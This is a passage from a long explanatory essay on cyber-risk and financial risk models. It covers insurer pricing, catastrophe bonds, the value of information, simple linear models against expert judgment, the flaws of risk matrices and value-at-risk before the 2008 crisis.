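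Other contracts cover only the part of a year's claims above a threshold, such as $60 million. Their price depends almost entirely on rare, large losses, where the models are weakest. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that reinsurers are using more of these contracts. The ten largest cyber reinsurers hold about 87% of the market, according to Howden Re, so if they rely on similar models, one mistake could affect most of the industry's reinsurance.

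A cyber catastrophe bond passes the risk to investors instead. They put up money as collateral and receive interest plus an extra payment, called the spread. If a large enough cyber event happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the collateral. Investors use a model to estimate how much they will lose in an average year, then compare this with the spread.

The nine cyber bonds in Howden Re's comparison paid spreads of 7% to 13.25%, well over twice their modelled losses, which were at most about 2.5% a year. If a bond has a modelled loss of 2% and a spread of 10%, actual losses can be three times what the model predicts and investors will still earn four percentage points more than they lose, on average. Some of the gap between spreads and modelled losses reflects the bonds' novelty and complexity rather than distrust of the models, and the gap has been narrowing.

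The bonds are still a small part of the market. S&P Global Ratings counted one new deal in 2026 by mid-July, a $35 million bond that protects the reinsurer Hannover Re against major cloud failures. It attributes the shortage of deals mainly to cheap and plentiful reinsurance, but says uncertainty about extreme losses also keeps investors cautious.

### How insurers protect themselves from their own models

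An insurer that caps its payments doesn't need to know the largest possible loss. It can also exclude events it can't price. Romanosky and colleagues found 17 kinds of covered loss and 58 kinds of exclusion across 67 policies. One insurer, for example, excluded losses involving industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants.

Limits and exclusions leave the most uncertain losses with the customer. Gilles Mawas, a risk expert at BNP Paribas, said in *Modelling cyber risk* that if a bank loses €3 billion to €5 billion and gets half of it back two years later, the money comes too late to save the bank.

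Insurers can also add a safety loading, an extra charge in case claims are higher than expected. If expected claims are $48,000 per customer, a 50% loading adds $24,000, so the insurer can pay its claims even if its estimate of the average was a third too low. The loading helps less with shared failures. Across 1,000 customers it raises $24 million a year, which would cover just over a quarter of a $90 million cloud failure.

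Insurers can also guard against model error by comparing several models. Suppose three models put an insurer's 1-in-200-year loss at $60 million, $90 million and $200 million. The insurer could hold enough capital for the highest figure, or find out which assumption causes the difference. Close agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because modellers have the same few large cyber events to learn from. The insurer also needs staff who understand the models. Green (2026) reports in *Cat losses topped $100 billion six years running. Who checks the models?* that insurers and brokers still depend on third parties, at a rising cost, to explain what catastrophe models mean.

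### Correction after the ransomware losses

Insurers learned they had charged too little when ransomware claims surged between 2019 and 2021. Gangs began publishing stolen files on "leak sites" at the end of 2019, which gave victims a second reason to pay. Most of the costs fell directly on customers, and Howden Re notes that insurers settled these claims fairly quickly, so insurers soon saw the losses.

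Insurers responded with higher prices, stricter terms and less cover. According to one estimate in *Cyber threat*, prices rose 32% worldwide in the year to June 2021, with some premiums up as much as 75%. Carlo Ramadoro of the broker Lockton recalled in Insurance Times that rates doubled "overnight". The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) reports that US premiums, excluding surplus lines, more than doubled between 2019 and 2021 to $4.6 billion, though part of that growth may have come from new customers.

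Insurers returned to profit within a few years. They did learn from experience, but only after losing money, and several things changed at once. Insurers demanded better security from customers, and victims became less willing to pay ransoms. Howden Re counts 1,460 posts on leak sites in 2020 and 8,158 in 2025, while the reported share of victims who paid fell sharply. An analyst who updated only the number of attacks would have greatly overestimated ransom payments. Howden Re also thinks insurers' uncertainty made the price rise steeper, so some of the later fall in prices may have reversed an overreaction.

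*Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that cyber insurance rates worldwide fell by 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the 13th quarterly fall in a row, although US rates were flat. Global Reinsurance's *Report from Howden's MGA arm warns sustained softening and rising exposures* puts the fall outside the US since late 2023 at 43%.

Claims have not fallen with prices. US insurers received nearly 50,000 claims in 2024, almost 40% more than the year before, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. The US loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims, reached 53% in 2025, passing 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge (Mixides, 2026, *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*). Prices rose immediately the last time the ratio passed 50%, but this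 time they were still falling.

Most insurers still make money at these prices, because a loss ratio of 53% leaves a good deal for expenses and profit. But if prices fall by 43% and claims stay the same, a loss ratio of 40% becomes 70%. Howden Re attributes the cuts largely to competition, since insurers prepared for growth in 2023 and 2024 that didn't arrive. An insurer with an accurate model may therefore charge less than the model implies in order to keep its customers, so falling prices don't show that insurers have lowered their estimates of the risk.

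Correction may also be slower this time. A growing share of claims comes from third parties, such as people suing over stolen data, and these take longer to settle. Howden Re compares them with claims on the insurance that covers company directors against lawsuits. In that market, claims and costs averaged about 170% of premiums over the five years before prices began to rise, partly because insurers initially underestimated their losses. S&P Global Ratings nevertheless thinks a gradual recovery in cyber prices is more likely than a sudden correction, and the flat US rates in the third quarter fit that view.

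Better shared records should help. The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, includes figures for each state for the first time, so an insurer can compare its own experience with that of a wider pool.

### Motives that have little to do with accuracy

A licensed insurer has to give its regulator a pricing formula whether or not it has good evidence for one. The pressure on other companies is less formal. Interviewees in *Cyber threat* thought that insurers might look more favourably on firms that use quantitative methods, and that regulators might be more lenient after an incident with firms that had used every available tool. The study has no evidence that insurers or regulators behave this way.

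A model can also protect the person who used it from blame. After a breach, a security chief with a written analysis can show that the decision followed a recognised method, even if the estimate was badly wrong. But the analysis can also be used against the firm. If it put the expected loss at $2 million a year and the cost of a rejected safeguard at $100,000, it would be strong evidence for someone suing the firm.

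Modelling firms, consultants and brokers earn money from the models or from the insurance that depends on them. Howden, Lockton and Marsh, whose index supplied the third-quarter figures above, are all brokers in this market. Their price data are probably sound, since they see many contracts, but they have reason to present cyber risk as something clients can measure and insure. Security vendors have an even simpler incentive, because a high loss estimate makes their products look like better value.

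Another reason is that a number carries authority. "A 1% chance of losing more than $3.5 million" sounds like a measurement, and most board members have no way to check it. *Cyber threat* warns that the more rigorous mathematics of quantitative methods may create unwarranted confidence, a complaint it also reports about risk matrices. That confidence can help a manager win an argument, provided nobody questions the inputs.

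### What continued use can prove

Continued use of a model would be good evidence of its accuracy if people found out when it was wrong and then stopped using it. Insurers come closest to doing this with ordinary claims, because they see thousands of them and lose money when they charge too little. An estimate of ordinary claims that insurers have kept using for several years therefore deserves some trust. A single company has too few serious attacks to get such feedback, so nobody there has reason to abandon a bad model. Insurers are in much the same position with extreme losses.

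Every organisation in the interview study used a risk matrix, even though the people responsible for the matrices spoke of false science. The popularity of loss models therefore doesn't show that they are accurate, since matrices are at least as popular. The bond investors' behaviour is more informative, because they had their own money at stake. They used the modelled losses as a starting point but required a payment more than twice as large.

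## When does a rough estimate beat no estimate?

A loss model can be badly wrong and still be worth using if the firm would make worse decisions without it. Defenders of rough estimates usually argue that the firm will make a decision with or without a model, and that any decision implies some view of the odds. They conclude that critics should compare the model with the judgement the firm would otherwise rely on, not with a perfect forecast.

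### Testing the argument

Soo Hoo's point that doing nothing is also a policy is hard to dispute, but firms often have more than two choices. They can wait a few months, run a cheap test, or buy something that would help whether the risk is high or low. A manager who says "we don't know enough to decide" may be choosing to wait, which is sensible if the delay would do little harm.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because a decision implies a limit on the odds only if the observer knows the firm's other assumptions. Take a simpler version of the invented firm's backup decision, in which a $50,000 control halves the chance of a $1 million loss this year. If the chance without the control is p, the control saves $500,000 × p on average, so it pays for itself when p is above 10%. A firm that turns it down is acting as if p were below 10%, but that could mean 9% or 0.1%. The manager may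 also have refused for another reason, such as doubting that the control works. A firm that a $1 million loss would bankrupt might sensibly buy the control even if p were 6%.

The third step holds, but it sets a high standard, because the model has to improve on an experienced person's judgment by enough to cover its own cost. *Why quantify risks?*, by the industrial safety assessor DNV, says many firms don't quantify their risks because a wrong decision wouldn't hurt them enough to justify the cost. It also points out that a firm can't tell whether an analysis is worth paying for without already having some idea of the risk.

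DNV defends numbers mainly for the discipline of having to consider the causes and consequences of each event in turn. It doesn't defend them for their precision, because different teams assessing the same chemical installation have produced widely varying results. A firm can benefit from that discipline even if the estimate is bad, but if discipline is all it wants, it could probably get much of it from a cheap analysis.

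### A wide range can be enough

An estimate only has to be accurate enough to show which side of the break-even point the firm is on. The table applies three rough estimates to the $50,000 control.

| Estimated chance of the loss | Average saving | Saving minus cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | $5,000 to $25,000 | −$45,000 to −$25,000 | Don't buy |
| 20% to 60% | $100,000 to $300,000 | $50,000 to $250,000 | Buy |
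| 5% to 20% | $25,000 to $100,000 | −$25,000 to $50,000 | Unclear |

The estimate in the second row is very vague, but it is enough to make the decision. More research might narrow it to 35–40%, and the firm would still buy. An analyst can save a lot of work by finding the break-even point first and then judging only whether the chance is above or below it, which is easier than estimating the chance itself.

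This works only if the range reflects the real uncertainty in every input that matters. If the loss could be $3 million instead of $1 million, the break-even chance falls to about 3%, which is inside an estimated range of 1% to 5%, so the estimate no longer settles the decision. An estimate can also mislead if its errors all lean the same way. In Soo Hoo's case study, for example, the data probably understated both the extent and the cost of computer crime.

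### What it is worth to know more

Suppose the firm is stuck in the third row and thinks the chance is either 5% or 20%, with each equally likely. If it buys the control, it gains $50,000 on average when the chance is 20% and loses $25,000 when the chance is 5%. Buying is therefore worth:

(0.5 × $50,000) − (0.5 × $25,000) = $12,500

Without more information, the firm should buy. If it could find out for certain which chance was right, it would buy only if the chance was 20%, and the decision would be worth 0.5 × $50,000 = $25,000 on average. That is $12,500 more than the decision is worth without the information, so the firm should pay at most $12,500 for any study of this question.

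Now suppose an assessor can say "high" or "low" and is right 80% of the time, whichever chance is the true one. The assessor says "high" half the time. After a "high", the firm should put 80% on the higher chance, and buying is worth:

(0.8 × $50,000) − (0.2 × $25,000) = $35,000

After a "low", buying is worth:

(0.2 × $50,000) − (0.8 × $25,000) = −$10,000

The firm therefore buys only if the assessor says "high", and the decision is worth 0.5 × $35,000 = $17,500. That is $5,000 more than without the assessor, so the firm should pay at most $5,000 for the advice.

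The advice quickly loses value as the assessor becomes less accurate. An assessor who was right 60% of the time would still know something about the risk, but buying would be worth $5,000 even after a "low" rating. The firm would buy either way, so the advice would be worth nothing. In this example, advice has value only when the assessor is right more than two-thirds of the time.

A theorem in decision theory generalises the example: free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision for somebody who knows how reliable the information is. In symbols, where a is an action, s is a signal and V(a) is the value of taking action a:

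average over s of [ max over a of E(V(a) | s) ] ≥ max over a of E(V(a))

Whatever the signal, the decision-maker can still take the action they would have taken without it. They switch only when the signal makes another action look better, so on average they can't do worse.

The theorem guarantees a good outcome only on average. One time in ten, the assessor will say "low" when the chance is really 20%, and the firm will go without a control it should have bought. Real analyses also cost money, and a written one may help someone who later sues the firm. The hardest condition to meet is knowing how reliable the information is. A manager who trusts a poor model too much can end up worse off than with no model.

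### Crude models against experts

Psychologists have measured how reliable experts and simple models are in fields where outcomes can be checked. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared experts with linear models, which multiply each of several measurements by a weight and add up the results. The weights in a "proper" model are the ones that best fit past outcomes, while those in an "improper" model are chosen some other way, such as by putting all the measurements on a common scale and weighting them equally.

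The models could be very simple. One predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they had sex. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they fought, while all 12 unhappy couples fought more often. The result was less striking in a follow-up with 27 people, where the correlation with their happiness ratings was 0.40 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

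The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes in five studies. For the "random weights" column, Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 models for each study. They chose a sensible direction for each weight (higher test scores raise the prediction, for instance) but picked its size at random.

| What people predicted | Experts or other judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
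|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of shapes in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Even the random weights matched or beat the judges on average. The fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Its judges were a university admissions committee, and Dawes could use the committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. With so few ratings, the committee's true correlation could plausibly have been as high as the model's. Everyone in the sample had also been admitted already, so the comparison leaves out any applicants the committee was right to reject.

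Dawes thought people are good at picking out what matters but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

In the study closest to business risk, 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Classifying the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities alone was 80% accurate. Dawes seems to have picked that ratio after the results were known, which makes it look somewhat better than it should, but only nine of the 43 officers beat it.

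A university dean dismissed such results because the model's correlation was only 0.4 and the committee's 0.2, saying, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the model explained 16% of the variation, compared with the committee's 4%, and asked why anyone assumed the rest was predictable. People make the dean's mistake when they reject a weak cyber forecast without asking whether a better one exists.

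Later research mostly supports Dawes, though its results are less dramatic. A 2000 review of 136 comparisons, summarised by CXO Advisory, found that models beat experts in 46% of them, lost in 6% and tied in about 48%. In a project that ran for almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict world events. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple algorithms did better than the experts, and that people without expertise did worse than the experts.

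All these researchers could compare predictions with many outcomes, but a firm facing rare attacks can't. Scarce feedback weakens expert judgment first. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who disagreed about much else, concluded that experience produces sound intuition only where events follow regular patterns and people soon learn whether they were right. A security chief who sees one serious attack in ten years gets very little such feedback.

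Having few records also hurts models with fitted weights. Dawes reports that they need 15 to 20 past cases for each measurement before they do better than equal weights, so a model with five measurements would need 75 to 100 serious incidents. Equal weights can be set without any past cases, which makes them attractive to a firm with few records. But the modeller still has to know whether a higher value on each measurement means more or less risk, and in cyber security that isn't always obvious. Simple comparisons have linked higher security spending to more break-ins, so a modeller who relied on that data would get some of these relationships backwards.

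Another difference is that Dawes's models mostly combined measurements, such as test scores, whereas much of the input to a cyber model is expert guesswork. The Hodgkin's study is a partial exception, because the doctors' descriptions were also judgements. But the researchers could work out the weights from 193 known survival times.

### Why models can disagree on amounts and agree on rankings

A correlation mostly shows whether a model puts cases in roughly the right order. Remus and Jenicke objected that it doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Dawes replied that most choices are comparisons, such as picking the best students from a pile of applications. His reply works for a firm that can afford three of ten possible safeguards. But a firm deciding whether to buy a single $50,000 control needs a dollar amount, and the correlations in his table don't show that crude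 models estimate amounts accurately.

Changing the weights in a risk model often changes its ranking of risks very little. Suppose one model scores risks as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Each score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. The two models will therefore rank risks similarly, even though they give more weight to different factors.

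If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two scores rises to about 0.93. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, it drops to 0.5. A negative correlation is a worry for cyber security, where common events often cost little and expensive ones are rare. Modellers who weight frequency and severity differently may well produce quite different lists.

An error that affects every estimate equally, like halving every EPSS probability, doesn't change their ranking. Errors that differ between estimates can change it, though much larger risks will usually still rank higher. If nine in ten estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth, and the errors are unrelated and lognormally distributed, a risk that is really ten times larger than another will rank higher about 88% of the time, but two risks of similar size will be ranked almost at random.

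The weights don't matter when one option is better than another on every measure. In the 1970s, people in Denver could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against injury and danger to bystanders when choosing bullets for the police. Researchers weighted all three equally and found a bullet that did better than the existing one on each, and the city adopted it. A firm may likewise find that one safeguard costs less than another and protects against more.

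### Hubbard's case for cyber security

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who writes about measurement, and Richard Seiersen, a security executive, applied this research to cyber security in their 2016 book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. In a passage quoted in Winterfeld's review of the book, they call existing scoring methods a failure and suggest that any apparent success is an "analysis placebo", which makes people feel better without improving their estimates. They also claim "overwhelming evidence" that quantitative, probabilistic methods are effective.

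Their alternative can be very simple. A chapter of the second edition, *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, recommends replacing each part of a risk matrix with a quantitative equivalent. An analyst who would have rated ransomware "medium" for likelihood and "high" for impact might instead estimate a 10% yearly chance and a cost of $200,000 to $5 million. Hubbard also trains people to calibrate their estimates and, before anyone collects more information, works out which information would be worth most.

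According to *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (Analytics, 2016), Hubbard tells people who say they have no data that somebody has done something similar before, that their firm has more data than they realise, and that it needs less than they think.

The $50,000 control shows when the last of these is true. Suppose the firm asks ten similar firms whether they had this kind of loss last year, and their losses are independent. The firm should buy the control if any of them did, but not if none did, because the higher chance of a loss would then be much less likely. The survey adds about $4,800 to the value of the decision, nearly as much as the assessor who is right 80% of the time. But asking only four firms would add nothing, because the firm would still buy even if none of them had a loss. If some firms didn't disclose their losses, the survey would be biased towards not buying.

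The most serious problem with Hubbard's case is that his methods haven't passed the test he sets for others. No trial has shown that firms using calibrated estimates and simulations lose less than firms using matrices. Analytics, which is sympathetic to him, concedes that incidents are rare, that firms often can't observe them directly, and that forecasts are hard to score, so a Monte Carlo simulation could be a placebo too. Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, had already made the broader complaint that there was no empirical evidence for a risk-based approach to protecting critical infrastructure. Exploring Possibility Space (2013) quotes and disputes his claim.

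Hubbard's answer is to test the parts of a model. Researchers have shown in many fields that training improves calibration and that formulas combine information better than people do, so he thinks anyone who believes cyber security is an exception should have to prove it. This is a reasonable starting point, and it is more than defenders of risk matrices can offer. But a model can still be wrong even if its parts have been tested well. An analyst can be well calibrated on small, frequent incidents but have no skill at judging a once-in-50-years attack, and a model can combine excellent estimates but leave out the scenario that matters.

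The research also supports methods simpler than many cyber models. Winterfeld's claim that statistical models beat expertise "every time" overstates a record with many ties, and the models that did well were often little more than rules of thumb. Schaltegger (2024), in *Rethinking decision making in cybersecurity*, argues that rules of thumb suit uncertain settings such as cyber security, and suggests them for spotting fraudulent emails and responding to incidents. A rule such as "fix any flaw that attackers are already using" is explicit, so people can check how often it works. Dawes's evidence supports using such a rule instead of an expert's general impression about as strongly as it supports using a simulation instead.

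### Alexander's case for made-up numbers

In a 2013 post on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander goes further than Hubbard and defends numbers that people have openly made up. He describes a student who refused to guess the chance that a computer would break down in a given month, because any figure would be invented. Alexander replies that an invented 5% still carries information, since everyone knows that computers rarely break in a given month. Even if the true figure is 20%, 5% is a better guide than no estimate.

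He accepts that this comparison is too easy, because the real alternative to a rough estimate is intuition. His main example is a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%.

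If a doctor forgot the 1% and had to guess it, a guess of 3% would give a final answer of 20%, and a guess of 0.3% would give 2.4%. Even a guess of 10%, ten times too high, would give 48%, which is still closer to the correct answer than the doctors' intuition was. Calculating from a plausible guess is therefore more accurate than relying on the doctors' intuition.

The example favors Alexander's argument, however, because the doctor knows exactly how the pieces fit together and has to guess only one of them. A reader commented on the post that somebody who multiplies ten or twenty such guesses may end up with a worse answer than a direct hunch. Splitting a question into parts can help people think, but each part adds its own error. If ten guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. If all ten are wrong in the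 same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

Another reader worried about false precision. Somebody who hears "a 0.05 probability" may assume that it came from a technical manual, whereas "a fairly small chance" makes it clear that nobody has looked into it. Alexander agreed that people should label made-up numbers as made up. As a simple check, his readers also suggested making up the numbers more than once and ignoring the result if it changes too much. One advised being especially suspicious of surprising conclusions that depend on a probability below one in 10,000.

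Alexander wants to use the calculation as a second opinion. He notes that reasoning with made-up numbers can lead people to give everything they own to a cult, a mistake that intuition is good at preventing. His critics sometimes attack a stronger position than this. Managers can sensibly use a cyber model the same way. If its estimate is far from an experienced colleague's, the manager has good reason to check what one of the estimates left out.

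### When one probability is not enough

Some critics object to giving certain events a single probability. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) answers that people already call one-off events "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and that a percentage expresses the same judgment more clearly. Someone planning a space mission would act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, though both are "unlikely". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI catastrophe scenarios, which are hard to use for choosing safeguards when they come without probabilities.

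Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin for someone who doesn't know which way it is biased. Paté-Cornell takes much the same view. She distinguishes the randomness of a die known to be fair from uncertainty about whether the die is fair, but holds that one probability can cover both.

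They are right about whether to buy the $50,000 control. A chance that is equally likely to be 5% or 20% averages 12.5%, and buying is worth $12,500 whether the firm knows the chance is 12.5% or is torn between the two. But more research before buying is worthless if the firm already knows the chance, whereas perfect information is worth $12,500 if it is torn. A single estimate of 12.5% leaves out the uncertainty, which the firm needs to know to decide whether to investigate further.

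An insurer would lose even more by relying on the single number. With 1,000 independent customers and a known 12.5% chance of loss, it can expect about 125 losses, and seldom fewer than 100 or more than 150. If the chance is the same for every customer but equally likely to be 5% or 20%, it will have about 50 losses or about 200. The average is still 125, but an insurer that held enough money for 150 claims would have an even chance of running short. Alexander answers that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a probability can ask, but an insurer has to build that information into its model.

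His claim that somebody with no knowledge at all should say 50% is harder to defend. Such a person would give a 50% chance that the next successful attack on the firm will start with an email, 50% that it will start with a stolen password, and 50% that it will start with a supplier. These add up to 150%, though the attack can start in only one of these ways. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* also criticizes his treatment of 50%, and stresses that assumptions should be explicit. The problem is smaller in practice because analysts almost always know something, but a probability based on very little can still depend on the wording of the question.

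Critics who reject single probabilities often prefer to use a range and make a choice that works tolerably well across all of it. A commenter on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends such methods, which researchers developed for "deep uncertainty". Suppose the firm will say only that the chance is between 5% and 20%, and finds a $5,000 measure that cuts it by an eighth. The measure gains $1,250 at the bottom of the range and $20,000 at the top, so it is worth buying anywhere in the range. The $50,000 control is worth more on average if 5% and 20% are equally likely, but it loses money at 5%. A cautious firm could reasonably prefer the smaller measure, though it would gain $30,000 less than with the control if the chance turns out to be 20%.

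The range still comes from somebody's judgement, and a critic can always ask why it stops at 20%. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, would drop the calculation. Masrani argues that people should instead propose actions, criticise them, taking longer when the decision matters more, and choose the action that best survives. A written model can help by giving critics something definite to attack. If several actions survive, Masrani advises continuing until only one is left, but a firm whose supplier wants an answer by Friday may not have time. If its only options are to buy the $50,000 control or do nothing, it will struggle to defend either choice without saying whether it thinks the chance is above or below 10%.

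## When is a risk model worse than none?

People often defend rough models by saying that some model is better than no model. The $50,000 control shows that this isn't always true. Buying it is worth $12,500 on average if the chance of the loss is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. Now suppose the manager doesn't know how accurate the assessor is and simply obeys, buying the control after a "high" rating and turning it down after a "low" one. If the assessor is right with probability q, whichever chance is the true one, obeying is worth:

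(0.5 × q × $50,000) − (0.5 × (1 − q) × $25,000) = $37,500q − $12,500

| Assessor's accuracy | Value of obeying | Compared with always buying |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $17,500 | $5,000 better |
| Two-thirds | $12,500 | No difference |
| 60% | $10,000 | $2,500 worse |
| 50% | $6,250 | $6,250 worse |

If the assessor is right 60% of the time, a manager who follows the rating loses $2,500 compared with always buying. A manager who knew the accuracy would ignore the rating, so the harm comes from misplaced trust. One who wrongly believed the accuracy was 80% might also pay $5,000 for the rating, bringing the total loss to $7,500.

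Whether the rating does harm depends on what the manager would have done without it. If the manager would otherwise have turned the control down, even deciding by coin toss is better by $6,250 on average.

The two-thirds figure assumes that the assessor is equally accurate about high and low risks. Suppose the assessor always recognises a 5% chance but mistakes a 20% chance for a low one 60% of the time. The assessor is then right 70% of the time, but following the advice is worth only $10,000, because missing a high risk costs twice as much as a false alarm. Models built on records that omit unreported attacks probably also understate high risks. Soo Hoo found that only the cheapest safeguards paid for themselves, but he suspected that the data behind this finding had the same bias.

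### Risk matrices that rank risks backwards

Managers rarely know how accurate a risk matrix is. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that its ratings can be wrong even when people fill it in correctly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of his examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category. The one-ounce leak counts as negligible and is rated "medium", while the 10-pound leak counts as marginal or worse and is rated "high". Yet the one-ounce leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times the other machine's total. An assessor could avoid the mistake by treating the small leaks as one continuous event, but then the rating would depend on how the assessor chose to count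 leaks.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that no choice of colours removes such mistakes completely. Risks with the same average loss lie along a curve, since a higher impact makes up for a lower likelihood, but the borders between cells are straight. As a minimum, Cox required every red risk to be larger than every green one. He added two more common-sense rules and found that the three together allow only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix. The cell with the highest likelihood and impact is red, every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest impact is green, and the other three cells are yellow.

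Even that matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a firm could lose up to $1 million and divides the likelihood and loss scales into thirds. A 30% chance of losing $950,000 is green, because 30% falls in the lowest likelihood row. A 35% chance of losing $350,000 is yellow. The average loss is $285,000 for the green risk and $122,500 for the yellow one.

Occasional mistakes like this don't make a matrix useless. If likelihood and impact are unrelated and evenly spread, a two-by-two matrix puts a "medium" risk and a "low" one in the right order about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. It can do worse than a guess when more likely events tend to cost less. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's extreme case, in which likelihood and impact always add up to the same total. In the table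 below, the likelihood plus the impact in millions of dollars is always 0.75, and the matrix divides its categories at 50% and $500,000.

| Chance | Impact | Rating | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| 30% | $450,000 | Low | $135,000 |
| 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

If every risk rated "medium" is smaller than every risk rated "low", a manager who fixes the higher-rated of two risks will choose wrongly every time the ratings differ. Tossing a coin would be better, because it would be wrong only half the time.

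Real risks won't fit this pattern exactly, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect roughly this pattern to be common, because organisations work hardest at making the worst events rare. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox accepted that matrices can be "very useful" when likelihood and impact rise together.

Defenders of matrices can point to a test by Vatanpour and colleagues, who used a matrix to rate 12 infections that donated blood can carry, based on Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so Cox's problem could have arisen. Even so, the infections rated "medium" had higher calculated risks than those rated "low". Wrong rankings appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections to fill gaps in the data. However, risks within the "low" category varied a thousandfold, so the matrix gave little help in choosing among those infections.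 The researchers concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

Their matrix probably did well because each category covered values about ten times larger than the one below it. On such scales, risks of equal size lie along straight diagonals. If an assessor numbers the categories in order and adds each risk's two numbers, any two risks whose totals differ by at least two will be ranked correctly. The National Bureau of Standards built its 1979 look-up table on the same principle. A firm can therefore keep its matrix and avoid much of Cox's problem, but only by giving every category a numerical range, which is already most of the work of estimating a loss.

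### Value-at-risk before the 2008 crisis

Banks had a far more mathematical tool, value-at-risk (VaR), which estimates how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst days. If a bank's one-day 1% VaR is $10 million, it should lose less than $10 million on 99% of days, as The Baseline Scenario's *The Economics of Models* (2009) explains. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used VaR to measure their trading risk and help decide how much capital to hold against it.

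Richard Bookstaber, who had managed risk at Salomon Brothers and Morgan Stanley, gave the US Congress a simplified method for calculating value at risk, or VaR (*Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*, 2009). The analyst lists everything in the portfolio and works out what it would have gained or lost on each of the past 250 trading days. The loss on the 25th worst day is a raw estimate of the 10% VaR, which the analyst then smooths by fitting a normal curve. For the 1% VaR, the raw estimate would depend on the two or three worst days of the year.

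VaR doesn't measure how large the losses are on the worst days. Taleb (2009), a former trader who also submitted testimony, warned that a lower VaR often means higher risk, so people can game the measure. For example, a trade might earn $1 million on 99.9% of days and lose $2 billion on the rest. Its 1% VaR would show no loss, because the bad day comes less than 1% of the time. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, the trade would on average earn $999 million and lose $2 billion. A trader with an annual bonus could earn a lot from it before the bad day came. A bank that limited its traders by VaR alone would also prefer this trade to a much safer one that lost $2 million on 2% of days.

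Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days beyond the VaR threshold. Touzet and colleagues describe it as a better measure of extreme risk. For the imaginary trade, it would be about $199 million. But the bank can calculate this only if it knows about the $2 billion loss, and a 250-day record has a 78% chance of not containing such a loss.

Some banks also left large holdings out of the calculation. These included collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were bundles of loans, many of them mortgages. According to Bookstaber, banks omitted some CDOs because they were off the balance sheet, too complex to model or too new. Few people worried, because the CDOs had the top credit rating.

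VaR can also make a crisis worse when many firms rely on it. When prices become more volatile, VaR rises, so lenders lend less and investors sell to stay within their limits. Prices then fall further, and VaR rises again. Bookstaber thought this had probably aggravated the Asian crisis of 1997. A single bank can't detect this danger from its own portfolio, because the danger depends on what other firms hold and how much they have borrowed.

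The hedge fund manager David Einhorn called VaR potentially catastrophic when it gives managers and regulators a false sense of security. The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009) quoted him comparing it to an air bag that works "except when you have a car accident". The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Subcommittee Examines the Role of Risk Modeling* said VaR was widely viewed as a key factor in the banks' extreme risk-taking.

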